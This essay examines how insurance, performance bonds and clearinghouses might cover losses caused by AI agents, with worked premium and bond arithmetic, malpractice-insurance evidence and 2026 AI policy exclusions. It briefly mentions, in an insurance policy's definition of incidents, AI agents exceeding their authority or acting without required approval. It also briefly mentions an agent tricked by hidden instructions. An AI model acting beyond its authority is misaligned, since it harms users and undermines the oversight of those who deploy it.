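# Insurance, bonds and clearinghouses as models for managing AI risk, and where the analogies break down

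## What insurance, bonds and clearinghouses do with uncertain losses

Insurance, performance bonds and clearinghouses are ways to settle in advance who pays for losses that people can foresee in general but cannot rule out in a particular case. A doctor buys malpractice insurance, which compensates patients harmed by the doctor's negligence. A builder buys a performance bond, under which another firm, the surety, guarantees to the owner that the builder will finish the work. A futures trader posts margin, a deposit against possible losses, with a clearinghouse, which stands between buyer and seller and guarantees the trade to both. In the 2020s, legal scholars, computer scientists and insurers began to propose the same arrangements for artificial intelligence, particularly for AI agents, which plan and take actions such as moving money or editing code with little human supervision.

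*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case. A user asks an AI agent to change US dollars into Canadian dollars by a deadline, for a small fee. If the agent sends $10,000 to the wrong account, the user may get the fee back, but the fee is only a few dollars. The $10,000 is an example of entrusted funds, which are the user's own money that the agent has to handle before anyone can check its work.

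In most deployments today, according to Hua and colleagues, the user pays the fee up front and bears any loss the agent causes. The user might sue the deployer (the company that put the agent to use) or the developer (the company that built it), but a lawsuit is slow and helps only if the defendant is liable and has the money. The same problem arises when a coding agent brings down a company's service, or when a tax agent files an incorrect return and the taxpayer owes a penalty. In each case, the possible loss is much larger than the fee.

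Hua and colleagues build their proposal on such cases, starting from the premise that technical safeguards make failure less likely but do not eliminate it. They give two reasons. Safety mechanisms weaken under adversarial prompting (inputs written to make a model misbehave), and language models are stochastic, so the same request can produce different outputs. The second reason is weaker, because a model that always gave the same output could still be wrong. The first is an observation about existing systems and is enough to support the premise. Three of the six authors work at companies with a stake in the payment protocol that the paper proposes, but the premise does not depend on the protocol, and it is no stronger than the accepted view that surgeons and builders can fail despite taking precautions.

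### Pooling and the fair premium

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000, and one company's loss makes no other company's loss more likely. In any year, a single company loses either $100,000 or nothing, but the group's total is fairly steady at about 10 losses, or $1 million. Each company's share is $1,000, which is the fair premium, the probability of the loss multiplied by its size.

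An insurer that charged exactly $1,000 would soon be in trouble. The number of losses varies from year to year, with a standard deviation of about 3, and in roughly four years out of ten there would be more than 10 of them. The insurer also has staff to pay, claims to investigate and investors who expect a return. The premium therefore includes a loading, which covers capital, costs and profit:

premium = p × L × (1 + λ)

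Here p is the yearly probability of a loss, L is its size, and λ is the loading as a fraction of the fair premium. If λ is 0.3, each company pays $1,300 and the insurer collects $1.3 million, enough to cover 13 losses. Ignoring running costs, the insurer falls short in about 13% of years. With another $700,000 of capital, it can cover 20 losses and falls short in fewer than two years in a thousand.

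Total losses are easier to predict in a larger pool. With 100,000 companies, the expected number of losses rises a hundredfold, to 1,000, while the standard deviation rises only tenfold, to about 31. The typical error falls from nearly a third of the expected total to about 3%, so a large insurer needs less capital per policy than a small one. This depends on the losses being independent. If all 1,000 companies in the smaller pool ran the same agent with the same defect, losses in one bad year could reach $100 million.

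Insurance can be a sensible purchase even though the companies pay more than their expected loss. Many firms could easily absorb $1,300 a year but would close if they had to find $100,000 at once. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight described the insurance principle as "converting a larger contingent loss into a smaller fixed charge".

### Risk and uncertainty

The arithmetic above takes the 1% as given. Knight is remembered mainly for asking where such a number comes from. He used "risk" only when people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics. He called a situation "uncertainty" when it is too unlike any other for anyone to form such a group.

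In practice insurers combine measured odds with judgment, and Knight ranked the insurance of his day by how much it relied on each. Life insurance came closest to the known odds of dice, because a medical examination, together with age, sex, residence, occupation and habits, sorts people into classes with stable death rates. Fire insurers had defined thousands of classes but still relied heavily on judgment. The underwriters at Lloyd's of London, who assessed risks, set the terms and agreed to bear the losses, relied on judgment most. They insured businesses against the postponement of a coronation, for which they had almost no data. Knight observed that if the estimates were conservative and competent, the premiums from even the oddest policies covered the losses, because errors on one venture offset errors on another.

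Missing statistics do not by themselves make a loss uninsurable. For Knight, the typical uninsurable risk was a businessman's own judgment, because the factors that determine whether a decision turns out well are inside the person who makes it, where an insurer can neither describe nor control them.

An AI agent fits awkwardly into this scheme. Deciding when and how to exchange a sum of money is the kind of judgment that Knight considered uninsurable. But an underwriter can run the same agent through 1,000 test exchanges and count the failures, which nobody can do with a businessman. It is much less clear whether the agent would fail at the same rate after the developer updates the model, or with customers who behave differently from those in the tests.

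### Moral hazard, adverse selection and judgment-proofness

Even with known odds a pool can fail, because cover and liability change what people do.

Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. A company with full cover for its agent's mistakes might stop paying an employee to check large transfers. The effect grows with the amount of cover, as Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out, and insurers usually respond by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder. (Trout works at a company that underwrites AI risks.)

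Adverse selection is the tendency of high-risk customers to buy cover, and of low-risk ones to decline it, when the insurer cannot tell them apart. Suppose half of the 1,000 companies have a 0.5% chance of the loss and the other half 1.5%. The average fair premium is still $1,000, but the careful companies expect to lose only $500, so many of them will leave. If they all do, the fair premium for the rest rises to $1,500. If the remaining companies also differ in risk, the safest of them may leave next. Economists call this unravelling. *Adverse Selection* (Hendren, 2023) gives the condition for it, which is that nobody is willing to pay the average cost of covering the people who want insurance more than they do, since those people are likely to be worse risks. George Akerlof set out the theory in 1970 and used it to explain why there was no market in health insurance for people over 65.

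A party is judgment-proof when it owns too little to pay for the harm it might cause, so it has no reason to fear liability beyond what it owns. In the standard example, from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one.

Let x be the cost of the care a party takes, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and L the harm an accident causes. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Suppose a party has assets y smaller than L, cares only about its average outcome, and is liable for every accident it causes. It will minimise x + p(x)y instead, and so take too little care. In the running example, suppose a safeguard costs $400 a year and halves the 1% chance of losing someone else's $100,000. It prevents $500 of expected harm, so it is worth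 having. But it reduces the expected loss of a company with $30,000 by only $150, so the company will not buy it.

Such a company is also unlikely to want insurance. Full cover at the fair price costs $1,000, of which $700 pays for harm that the victims would otherwise bear. Shavell showed that, where liability does not depend on fault, even a risk-averse party will buy no cover if its assets are below some critical level. If insurance is voluntary, the firms most likely to leave a victim unpaid therefore have the least reason to buy it. This result is part of the case for making cover compulsory, as most countries do for drivers.

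### How the comparison with AI arose

In *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, the lawyer Curtis Karnow (1996) proposed a "Turing Registry" for software agents. A developer would submit an agent for certification and be quoted a price that rose with the agent's degree of automation. Karnow distinguished the registry from ordinary insurance. It would compensate people injured by unpredictable software when the causation that the law usually requires would be hard to prove.

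The legal scholar Anat Lior made the fuller argument for insurance in *Insuring AI* (2022). Lior objected that no single insurer knows enough to price every kind of AI on one general register, and proposed relying on existing lines of insurance. Motor insurers would cover self-driving cars, and the insurers of doctors and lawyers would cover systems that take over parts of their work. Fire insurance in the late eighteenth century is a precedent. Insurers had based their premiums on domestic workshops, but factories then concentrated far more property under one roof. For a time, premiums often failed to cover the losses from mill fires. The insurers collected new data and raised their rates, and the business survived.

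Lior also applied Knight's distinction and classed AI accidents as a risk, not an uncertainty. Terrorism is hard to insure because attacks are too rare and too varied to yield a probability. Lior argued that AI accidents are closer to car and workplace accidents because they are frequent, limited in size, and similar to the accidents that happened when people did the same job. The argument is persuasive for self-driving cars, because insurers know the accident record of human drivers well. But it assumes that most AI products do one narrow task in place of a person, which was reasonable in 2022. No single human job matches an agent that can book travel, edit code and move money, so insurers have no single accident record to use for it.

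Later work widened the comparison. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) drew on motor insurance to suggest premiums tied to safety standards, and compulsory cover for developers or deployers. Hua and colleagues then compared AI agents with seven other settings in a table. Professionals carry liability insurance, builders and government contractors provide bonds, and traders post margin at a clearinghouse. In online marketplaces, a third party holds the buyer's payment in escrow until the seller delivers. Some lenders take collateral, assets the borrower pledges in advance and loses on default. The table's last row is Hua and colleagues' own protocol for AI agents, which combines escrow, collateral and underwriting.

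The table shows that strangers in many trades refuse to rely on trust alone, and that someone has usually found a way to sell them a guarantee. Those guarantees work only under certain conditions, which differ a good deal between arrangements, and the table doesn't show whether failures of AI agents meet them.

### The three arrangements side by side

Hua and colleagues list the party that bears the remaining risk in each industry, and for construction they name the insurer or surety. Grouping the two leaves out the main difference between an insurance policy and a bond. A surety that pays a claim can recover the money from the bonded party, meaning the builder or other firm whose performance it guaranteed, whereas an insurer cannot recover it from the policyholder. The builder therefore bears the loss until it can no longer pay, and the surety bears only the rest. The surety's fee is closer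 to the price of a loan guarantee than to a share of expected losses.

| | Liability insurance | Performance bond | Margin and clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays in advance | The policyholder, through a premium | The bonded party, through a fee to the surety | Both traders, through margin; clearinghouse members also pay into a default fund |
| Who bears the loss in the end | The insurer, up to the policy limit | The bonded party; the surety if that party cannot pay | The defaulting trader; then the clearinghouse and its members |
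| Can the payer reclaim the money? | Not from the policyholder | Yes, from the bonded party | It keeps the defaulter's margin and can claim the rest |
| What it needs in order to work | Many comparable cases | A promise that outsiders can verify | A price for the position every day |

All three arrangements would repay the user's lost $10,000, but the money would come from different sources. Under an insurance policy, it would come, in effect, from other deployers' premiums. With a bond, a surety would pay the user and then bill the deployer. A clearinghouse would require the deployer to deposit money before the agent handles the user's funds, and the loss would come out of that deposit first.

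Moral hazard is mostly a problem of insurance, because with bonds and clearinghouses, losses come out of the deployer's own money first. Margin also deals directly with judgment-proof deployers by requiring them to post assets before the work starts, and a surety can refuse to guarantee a firm that could never repay it. These requirements may prevent small firms with little capital from offering the service.

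AI agents have the most trouble with the last row of the table. Insurance needs enough similar and independent failures for someone to estimate p. A bond needs a promise whose breach an outsider can recognise, such as "change $10,000 into Canadian dollars by Friday" rather than "give sound financial advice". A clearinghouse needs a current market price so that it can recalculate each trader's losses at least daily and demand more margin before they can grow. The market supplies a price for the Canadian dollar, but not for the chance that an agent will send the money to the wrong account.

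## Malpractice insurance as a model for covering AI mistakes

Malpractice insurance covers skilled work that sometimes goes wrong even when competent people do it, and American insurers can price it using decades of claims. That makes it the obvious model for covering an AI agent's mistakes. Lawyers, architects and financial advisers buy a similar product, professional liability or errors and omissions (E&O) insurance.

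### From application to renewal

A doctor applying for malpractice coverage tells the insurer their specialty, where they practice, which procedures they perform and any past claims. The insurer relies on these answers, and the doctor can lose coverage if one is false. The *Lawyers’ Professional Liability Insurance Policy* (2026) from The Bar Plan, a mutual insurer in Missouri, makes the application part of the contract.

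Specialty and location determine most of a doctor's premium. Jena, Seabury and colleagues (2011), in *Malpractice Risk According to Physician Specialty*, studied 40,916 doctors insured by one large company between 1991 and 2005. In an average year, 7.4% faced a claim and 1.6% had a claim that led to a payment. The yearly chance of a claim ranged from 2.6% in psychiatry to 19.1% in neurosurgery. Location can matter even more. The US General Accounting Office (2003), in *Medical Malpractice Insurance*, found that in 2002 the largest insurer in Florida quoted general surgeons in Dade County a rate of $174,300, while the largest insurer in Minnesota quoted them $10,140.

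The doctor's own record changes the premium much less. Many insurers give a discount for years without a claim or add a surcharge after several claims, but few base the price mainly on the individual's history. One reason is that a single claim is weak evidence about a doctor's skill. If every doctor had the same 7.4% chance of a claim each year, about a third would still face at least one in five years. A longer record is more informative. Studdert, Bismark and colleagues (2016), in *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims*, found that about 1% of American doctors accounted for 32% of paid claims over ten years. Compared with doctors who had one paid claim, those with three had about three times the risk of another. Lawyers' insurers also spread risk across broad groups. LAWPRO (2026), which provides compulsory cover to lawyers in Ontario, starts from a single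 base premium of C$3,250 for C$1 million of cover per claim.

Most malpractice policies are claims-made, which means that the policy in force when the patient claims pays. If a doctor makes a mistake in 2024 and the patient sues in 2026, the 2026 policy covers it, as long as the doctor had no reason to expect the claim when that policy began. This lets the insurer settle its accounts for each year without waiting a decade for late lawsuits. But anyone who stops practising needs extra "tail" cover for claims that arrive afterwards. Under The Bar Plan's policy, a lawyer who leaves private practice pays a full year's premium for 12 months of tail cover, or two and a half times that for unlimited cover. Lawyers who retire at 55 or later, after three years with the company, get the unlimited tail free. A start-up that sold an AI tax service and closed before the tax office found the errors would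 also need tail cover, but there might be nobody left to buy it.

The insurer hires lawyers to defend a claim, and their fees often count towards the same coverage limit as compensation. The Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund's *Coverage Plan* gives each lawyer $300,000 a year for defence and damages together, plus $75,000 for defence alone. The Bar Plan needs the policyholder's consent to settle, while the Oregon fund may settle at its own discretion. Doctors care who makes this decision because American insurers must report malpractice payments to a federal data bank that hospitals consult before letting a doctor practise.

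Cover usually lasts a year. Under The Bar Plan's policy, the firm must then submit a complete new application, and the insurer decides whether to insure it again and on what terms.

### Claims, injuries and safer care

An insurer sees claims, which are a poor guide to how many mistakes doctors make. The best-known evidence comes from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, in which doctors reviewed about 30,000 patient records from 1984 at 51 New York hospitals. They judged that treatment had injured 3.7% of patients, and that negligence caused a little over a quarter of those injuries. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and colleagues, 1991) then matched the records to the state's malpractice claims. Only eight of the 280 patients whom the reviewers considered negligently injured had filed a claim, or about 1.5% after weighting for how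 the study drew its sample. For most of the claims in the sample, the reviewers had found no negligent injury in the patient's records.

For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006), specialist doctors reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five insurers and found no error in 37% of them. Insurers paid 73% of the claims involving an injury from error and 28% of those involving an injury but no error, and the payments without error were smaller on average. So once a patient has claimed, the system separates valid claims from invalid ones fairly well, though far from perfectly. The larger failure is that most negligently injured patients never claim.

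Medical malpractice claims are also slow and expensive to resolve. Studdert and colleagues found that claims took an average of five years from injury to resolution, and that for every dollar of compensation, another 54 cents went to lawyers, experts, courts and other administration. Payments for claims involving errors averaged more than $500,000. Few lawyers would take such a case for a user who lost $10,000 to an AI agent's mistaken transfer, so AI insurance modelled on medical malpractice would leave many small losses unpaid. However, a deployer can log everything an agent does, and an insurer with access to the logs could count mistakes that never became claims.

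The evidence that liability makes care safer is weak. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which compared places or periods with more and less liability pressure. Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no association with liability risk and five found limited evidence of one. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used an American rule that barred serving soldiers from suing over treatment at military hospitals. Inpatient care there was about 5% less intensive for these soldiers than for patients who could sue, with no measurable harm to the soldiers.

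Some evidence suggests that liability does prevent medical mistakes. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable hospital complications gradually became more common in five states that capped malpractice damages in the early 2000s than in states without new caps. But most of this research compares somewhat more liability with somewhat less, so it cannot show what would happen with none. The doctors studied were also insured, at premiums that barely depended on their own records, so most of them had little money at stake. If AI insurers set premiums the same way, their customers would have equally little financial reason to take care.

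### The anesthesia Closed Claims Project

People who want insurers to make AI safer often cite the Closed Claims Project, which the American Society of Anesthesiologists began in the mid-1980s. Anesthesiologists read insurers' files on closed malpractice claims and recorded what had gone wrong on a standard form. *Adverse Respiratory Events in Anesthesia* (Caplan, Posner and colleagues, 1990) covers the first 1,541 claims. Breathing problems accounted for 34%, and 85% of those ended in death or brain damage. The reviewers judged that better monitoring would have prevented 72% of them. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, and capnographs, which measure carbon dioxide in the breath, were available by then, and some malpractice insurers gave discounts to anesthesiologists who agreed to use them.

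Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the project produced practices that "helped drive a sharp reduction in fatalities", and they recommend it as a precedent for AI. Trout's employer sells AI insurance. In *Perioperative and Anaesthetic-related Mortality in Developed and Developing Countries*, Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues (2012) combined 87 studies with more than 21 million operations under general anesthesia. They found that deaths due solely to anesthesia did fall, from 357 per million before the 1970s to 52 in the 1970s and 1980s, and to 34 in the 1990s and 2000s.

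Most of that fall came before the project could have had any effect. Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted monitoring standards in 1985 and the society followed in 1986, years before Caplan and colleagues published, so the standards were not simply the project's product. *Trends in Anesthesia-related Death and Brain Damage* (Cheney, Posner and colleagues, 2006), a later study by the project's own researchers, found that the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell steadily from 1975 to 2000, and that the fall seemed unrelated to the spread of the two monitors. A Danish-led randomised trial of pulse oximetry (Moller, Johannessen and colleagues, 1993) found no significant difference in deaths or complications. But at a death rate of about 50 per million, only about one death from anesthesia would be expected among its 20,802 patients, so the trial could not have shown whether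 oximetry prevents such deaths.

The project appears to have found a common, preventable cause of patient deaths and helped persuade doctors to guard against it. It doesn't deserve credit for most of the improvement in survival, and claims files alone could never measure that improvement because they don't record how many operations went well. The project also had an easier task than an AI version would. All its files concerned one kind of work, and a third of the cases had a similar cause, for which a monitor was already on the market.

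### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Until recently, most policies did not mention AI, so they covered AI losses by default, which lawyers call silent cover. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with the early 2000s, when ordinary business policies turned out to cover hacking losses that nobody had priced. Insurers responded by excluding cyber losses and selling separate cyber policies. According to Trout and colleagues, most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is still silent, mainly in cyber, professional and general liability policies.

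Underwriters know little about the AI risk they have taken on. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market. The survey found that insurers often could not tell whether a customer used AI and collected little data about it when they wrote policies.

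In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for harm that arose out of "generative artificial intelligence". The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to policies that cover a company's products and finished work. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) for CG 40 48 defines generative artificial intelligence as any machine-based system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", including text and code, which includes any agent built on a language model.

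The words "arising out of" leave much more room for argument. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, describes a company that uses AI to investigate workplace accidents. If an AI-written finding contributes to a later injury, the insurer may refuse to pay because of the connection to AI, even if people made most of the mistakes. (The example comes from a white paper whose co-author, Haven Safety AI, sells an AI tool for such investigations.)

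CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI, and that state regulators had approved more than 80% of these requests by April. Rosanes counts 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-year. The records are of filings rather than policies, so they do not support the headline's "thousands of CGL policies". A filing permits an insurer to use an exclusion, and AIG, which obtained that permission, has said it has no current plans to do so.

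For AI agents, professional or technology E&O cover matters more than general liability. General liability pays for injuries and damaged property, and would not normally have covered the $10,000 sent to the wrong account, which is a purely financial loss. Some insurers have written much broader AI exclusions for E&O policies. *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* (National Law Review, July 2025) reports that W.R. Berkley drafted one for its E&O and directors' liability policies, barring claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", the trade association of independent insurance agents, the wording extends to use "by any person or entity". Read literally, that would include a supplier's AI, or an opponent's. *AI Exclusions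 in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes a form that is narrower in one respect, since it applies only to use "by the insured", but it excludes any claim "in any way involving" that use.

In May 2026, Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks* reported that such exclusions were still uncommon in professional cover. Brokers said that most E&O policies did not mention AI, although some law firms, architects and medical facilities had faced sweeping exclusions. One underwriter had seen none yet in financial services, where insurers were asking clients how much AI output reached customers. Other insurers had begun to cover AI losses only up to a sub-limit, a fraction of the policy's full amount. Big "I"'s *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* found, however, that cyber insurers still covered deepfake fraud.

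Many of the warnings about lost cover come from people with something to sell. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI, said that insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they write it in (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). John Doyle, who heads Marsh, a broker that makes money by arranging cover, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI liability policies, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the standard exclusions immediately. The filings confirm that insurers want the option to exclude AI, but they do not support that forecast.

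### Policies that name AI

A smaller group of insurers has instead added explicit AI cover to their policies. OMIC, a medical malpractice insurer for eye doctors, announced in *Coverage enhancements coming in 2026* (2025) that its policy would specifically cover the use of AI tools in treating patients. CFC, a British specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven products in June 2026, according to CSIS, and to its intellectual property policy in September, according to McGee's *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (2026). Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adopting explicit wording, while American insurers are concentrating on exclusions.

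Insurers set very different conditions for covering AI. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool that screens mortgages, but only after evaluating the tool. Beazley asks customers structured questions about how they govern AI. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October 2026, plans to monitor every agent a customer runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026). Testudo promises not to conduct intrusive audits. It covers financial loss, defamation, injury and other harm from AI outputs, but it sells only to companies that use other firms' AI, which excludes developers and companies that customise a foundation model to build their own product. CSIS puts the highest limits for specialist AI cover at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

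The policy that most directly addresses AI agents goes on sale on January 1, 2027. Cowbell, an American cyber insurer, designed it for small and medium-sized businesses whose agents handle payments, customer service and other operations. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the policy applies to an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, or producing an inaccurate or unsafe output. The term also includes "model drift", a gradual change in how a model behaves. The policy may pay for investigating the incident, usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop, and claims by other people.

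This avoids the question of whether anyone was negligent, at least for the business's own losses. It is less clear that the policy would pay for the mistaken $10,000 transfer. Misreading an account number would produce an inaccurate output and so count as an AI Incident. But the cover for lost funds applies to money lost through manipulation, unapproved actions or control failures, and a mistake by a properly authorised agent might involve none of these. The money also belonged to the user, so the deployer might have to rely on the separate cover for other people's claims. The published examples of that cover are discrimination, infringement, injury and property damage, but the list is not complete, and the answer will depend on the policy's full wording.

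Bacudo (2026) reported in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* that Cowbell will sell the policy on a "non-admitted" basis. In the United States, that means state regulators do not approve its wording and price as they do for ordinary policies, and a state guarantee fund will generally not pay claims if the insurer fails. In August 2026, Rosanes had found no admitted product that replaced the cover the exclusions removed (*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*).

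### An AI agent in a law firm

Suppose a law firm has an AI agent manage a client's case, and the agent misses the deadline for filing suit. None of the 23 exclusions in The Bar Plan's policy mentions AI, and neither do the titles of the 22 exclusions in the Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund's *2026 PLF Primary Coverage Plan* (2026). These policies don't address AI, so whether they cover the mistake depends on how their ordinary terms apply to an agent.

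The agent itself is not insured. The Bar Plan covers the firm's lawyers and any "non-lawyer natural person" who works for the firm under a named lawyer's supervision. Oregon's plan covers errors by the lawyer, by other lawyers or paralegals with the same cover, and by employees. Both definitions would include a human assistant who missed the deadline, but not software.

Silent professional cover therefore pays for an agent's error only when a person has also failed to supervise the agent properly. Usually someone has, because a lawyer who never checked the deadline has failed to do something lawyers ought to do. To that extent, Kalinich is right in *Mind Your Business* that a robust lawyers' policy can deal with many AI risks (Kalinich works for Aon, a broker that sells such policies). But as agents become more reliable, trusting them without checking becomes more reasonable. A lawyer might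 then meet the standard of care, the level of care the law expects, even though the client loses the case because of the agent's error. If the lawyer wasn't negligent, there may be no liability for the policy to cover.

Malpractice insurance does not cover some failures even when a lawyer was careless. The Bar Plan excludes claims that arise from unauthorised access to a computer system or misuse of one. An insurer could invoke that exclusion if an outsider had tricked the agent with hidden instructions. Oregon's plan does not count moving money into or out of a client trust account as a legal service, so it would probably not cover the loss if an agent sent a client's $10,000 to the wrong account.

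The most visible AI failures in law would often produce no covered claim either. By May 2026, Testudo had counted 720 American incidents in which courts or regulators sanctioned or disciplined a lawyer for filing material that AI had invented, according to Insurance Insider US. The largest fine was $110,000. Both policies pay damages to people the lawyer harmed, but neither counts fines or sanctions as damages. A client who lost a case because of the invented material could still claim.

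Several clients with the same complaint may have to share one coverage limit. In an example from Oregon's plan, a firm uses a single formula to value many asbestos cases. If clients sue because the formula was wrong, all their claims count as related, and the plan pays no more than $300,000 in total. An AI agent that handles every client's case alike looks much like that formula. If the same bad advice from an agent cost 100 clients $10,000 each, the plan would pay at most $3,000 per client on average. Read literally, the plan might even group claims against unconnected firms that used the same defective agent, because its exception for independent lawyers does not apply when the claimants rely on a common theory of liability.

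The Bar Plan's policy also shows how closely a professional insurer tracks the people it covers. When a new lawyer joins the firm, the policy covers that lawyer for only 60 days, and only if the firm notifies the insurer and submits an application. The insurer may then change the premium. The clause does not apply when a firm replaces one AI model with another, although the new model might do more of the firm's work than any new lawyer.

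A firm or insurer that pays the client can expect to recover little from the agent's developer. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit OpenAI's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and reports that other developers offer comparable terms. Under such terms, a firm that pays $20,000 a year for its agent could recover at most $20,000, however much the client had lost. Developers do protect customers against some intellectual property claims, but that protection does not cover a missed deadline.

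## Performance bonds and money forfeited on failure

A performance bond has three parties. A builder, the bonded party, promises an owner a bridge of a certain design by a certain date. A surety, usually an insurance company, promises the owner to put things right if the builder fails, up to a fixed sum. The builder in turn promises to repay whatever the surety spends. (Catastrophe bonds are a different instrument, despite the name. Investors who buy them lend money that they lose if a disaster strikes, and nobody guarantees any work.)

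### From vetting to recovery

A surety tries to guarantee only builders that will not fail. Before signing, it examines the builder's accounts, debts, and past and current projects, and it may ask the builder's owners to pledge their own property. A refusal is useful information for anyone thinking of hiring that builder. The US government has required performance bonds on most large federal construction contracts since 1935.

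If the work goes wrong, the owner formally declares the builder in default. The surety investigates and, if it accepts the claim, can finance the original builder, hire a replacement, or pay the owner the extra cost of finishing. Suppose the contract price was $10 million, the owner has paid $6 million, and a replacement asks $6 million to complete the bridge. The owner still holds $4 million, so the surety pays the missing $2 million and then claims it from the builder. According to *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (Boyd, 2001), the common law gives the surety this right even without a written agreement.

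This right to recover makes a bond closer to credit than to insurance, and it greatly reduces a surety's expected losses. Suppose builders fail to finish one job in ten, and each failure adds $2 million in costs, but they can repay the surety after nine out of ten failures. An insurer with no right to recover would expect to lose $200,000 per contract. The surety expects to lose only $20,000, because it loses money only when the builder both fails and cannot repay. Like a bank, it therefore worries mainly about solvency. Boyd reports that sureties tend to charge a simple percentage of the amount guaranteed, which depends mostly on the risk of bankruptcy, while insurers vary their prices much more with the risks each customer poses. A bank's letter of credit does almost the same job as a bond, since the bank also pays only if its customer defaults.

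Boyd uses landfills to show which obligations suit bonds and which suit insurance. The operator knows it will have to cap the site, replant it and monitor it, so regulators usually accept a bond for that work. Nobody knows whether the landfill will contaminate the groundwater or make the neighbours ill, so operators usually cover those losses with insurance. Similarly, an AI agent's deployer can promise to exchange a sum of money by Friday, but cannot list in advance all the harm the agent might do to strangers.

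### Putting more money at stake

Regulators sometimes demand bonds to protect third parties, and Shavell's judgment-proof argument explains why. An AI company might have $20 million in assets and a system with a 2% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. The company could cut that chance to 1% by spending $300,000 a year. This would prevent $1 million of expected harm a year, for a net benefit to society of $700,000. But the company can lose no more than $20 million, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by only $200,000 a year, and it declines to pay for it.

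Now suppose the company must find a surety to guarantee another $30 million, payable once the company's own assets are gone. A surety that knew the risk and charged only its expected loss would ask $600,000 a year without the precaution and $300,000 with it. That saving, added to the $200,000 benefit to the company's own assets, makes the precaution worth $500,000. This is more than its $300,000 cost, so the company pays for it. Any bond above $10 million would make the precaution worth more than it costs, but a smaller bond would leave more of the victims' losses unpaid.

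Shavell's model covers insurance and minimum asset requirements, but the same arithmetic applies to surety bonds. The table leaves out the small reduction in the company's assets from paying a fee or premium.

| Arrangement | Value of the precaution to the company | Does it spend $300,000? |
|---|---|---|
| No bond or insurance | $200,000 | No |
| $30 million bond, with a fee that tracks care | $500,000 | Yes |
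| $30 million bond, with a flat fee | $200,000 | No |
| Another $30 million of the company's own money, held as a deposit | $500,000 | Yes |
| Insurance for the full $100 million, with a flat premium | Nothing | No |

A bond makes a company more careful only if the surety can see the company's precautions and charges a lower fee in return. With a flat fee, the bond still pays victims but does not change the company's incentive to be careful, whereas full insurance at a flat premium removes that incentive altogether.

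A deposit works even when nobody can observe how careful a company is, because the company loses its own money after an accident. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, showed that in such cases requiring firms to hold more assets can work better than requiring them to insure. In one of the paper's examples, a person with assets of 50 pays 2.49 for a precaution that cuts the chance of losing them from 15% to 10%, which is worth 2.5. If the law makes that person buy insurance, even a premium of 1 reduces the assets at stake to 49 and the value of the precaution to 2.45, which is less than it costs, so the person stops taking it.

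Asset requirements also keep out some firms whose products are worth having. In an example from Shavell's 1986 paper, a chemical plant might cause several million dollars of harm, but an accident is so unlikely that the expected harm is only about $100,000. A rule demanding $2 million in assets would exclude operators who could pay for that expected harm. Partly for this reason, the later paper found that the best requirement is always lower than the harm itself.

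Shavell argued that such requirements tend to do more harm than good when the possible victims are a firm's own customers, because customers who know the risk will pay less for a dangerous product. That would favour bonds for AI systems that can injure outsiders over those that can only lose their users' money. But the argument assumes customers are well informed, and few people who hand $10,000 to an AI agent know how often it misdirects a payment.

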